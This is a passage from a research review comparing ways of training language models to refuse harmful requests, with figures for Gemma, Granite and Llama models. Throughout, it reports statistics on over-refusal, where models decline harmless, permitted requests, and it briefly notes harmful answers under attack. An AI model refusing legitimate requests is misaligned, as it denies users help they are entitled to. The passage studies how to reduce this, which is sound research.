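Retraining a model offers more control than editing it afterwards. In Gemma 2 2B, Coalson and Hong varied how much weight training gives to preserving replies to harmless requests. Raising this weight from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless requests answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, while harmful answers under attack rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. In Gemma 2 9B, training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model raised the share of harmless requests answered from 86.1% to 94.4%, with similar robustness.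 Granite 4.1 8B, a newer model trained the same way, answered 100% of the 50 XSTest prompts after training, up from 94%. Redundant refusal therefore doesn't have to increase over-refusal if the developer can retrain the model.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned three base models with example replies, examples that included reasoning about safety, or preferences between replies. No method gave them all three properties they wanted: refusal spread over many components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits could correct. Reasoning examples produced the most distinctive refusal directions. In Gemma 2 9B, over-refusal was 0.8% with reasoning examples, compared with 36.0% with plain examples and 31.6% with preferences. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, over-refusal was 42.8% even with reasoning examples.

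These differences may not come from the training method alone. Nguyen and colleagues used 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts for the two example-based methods, but a different set of 11,179 prompts for preference training. Their study did not include fail-closed training. To test directly how fail-closed training affects correctability, researchers could apply the same over-refusal edit to versions of one model from before and after that training, then compare how many mistaken refusals remain in each.
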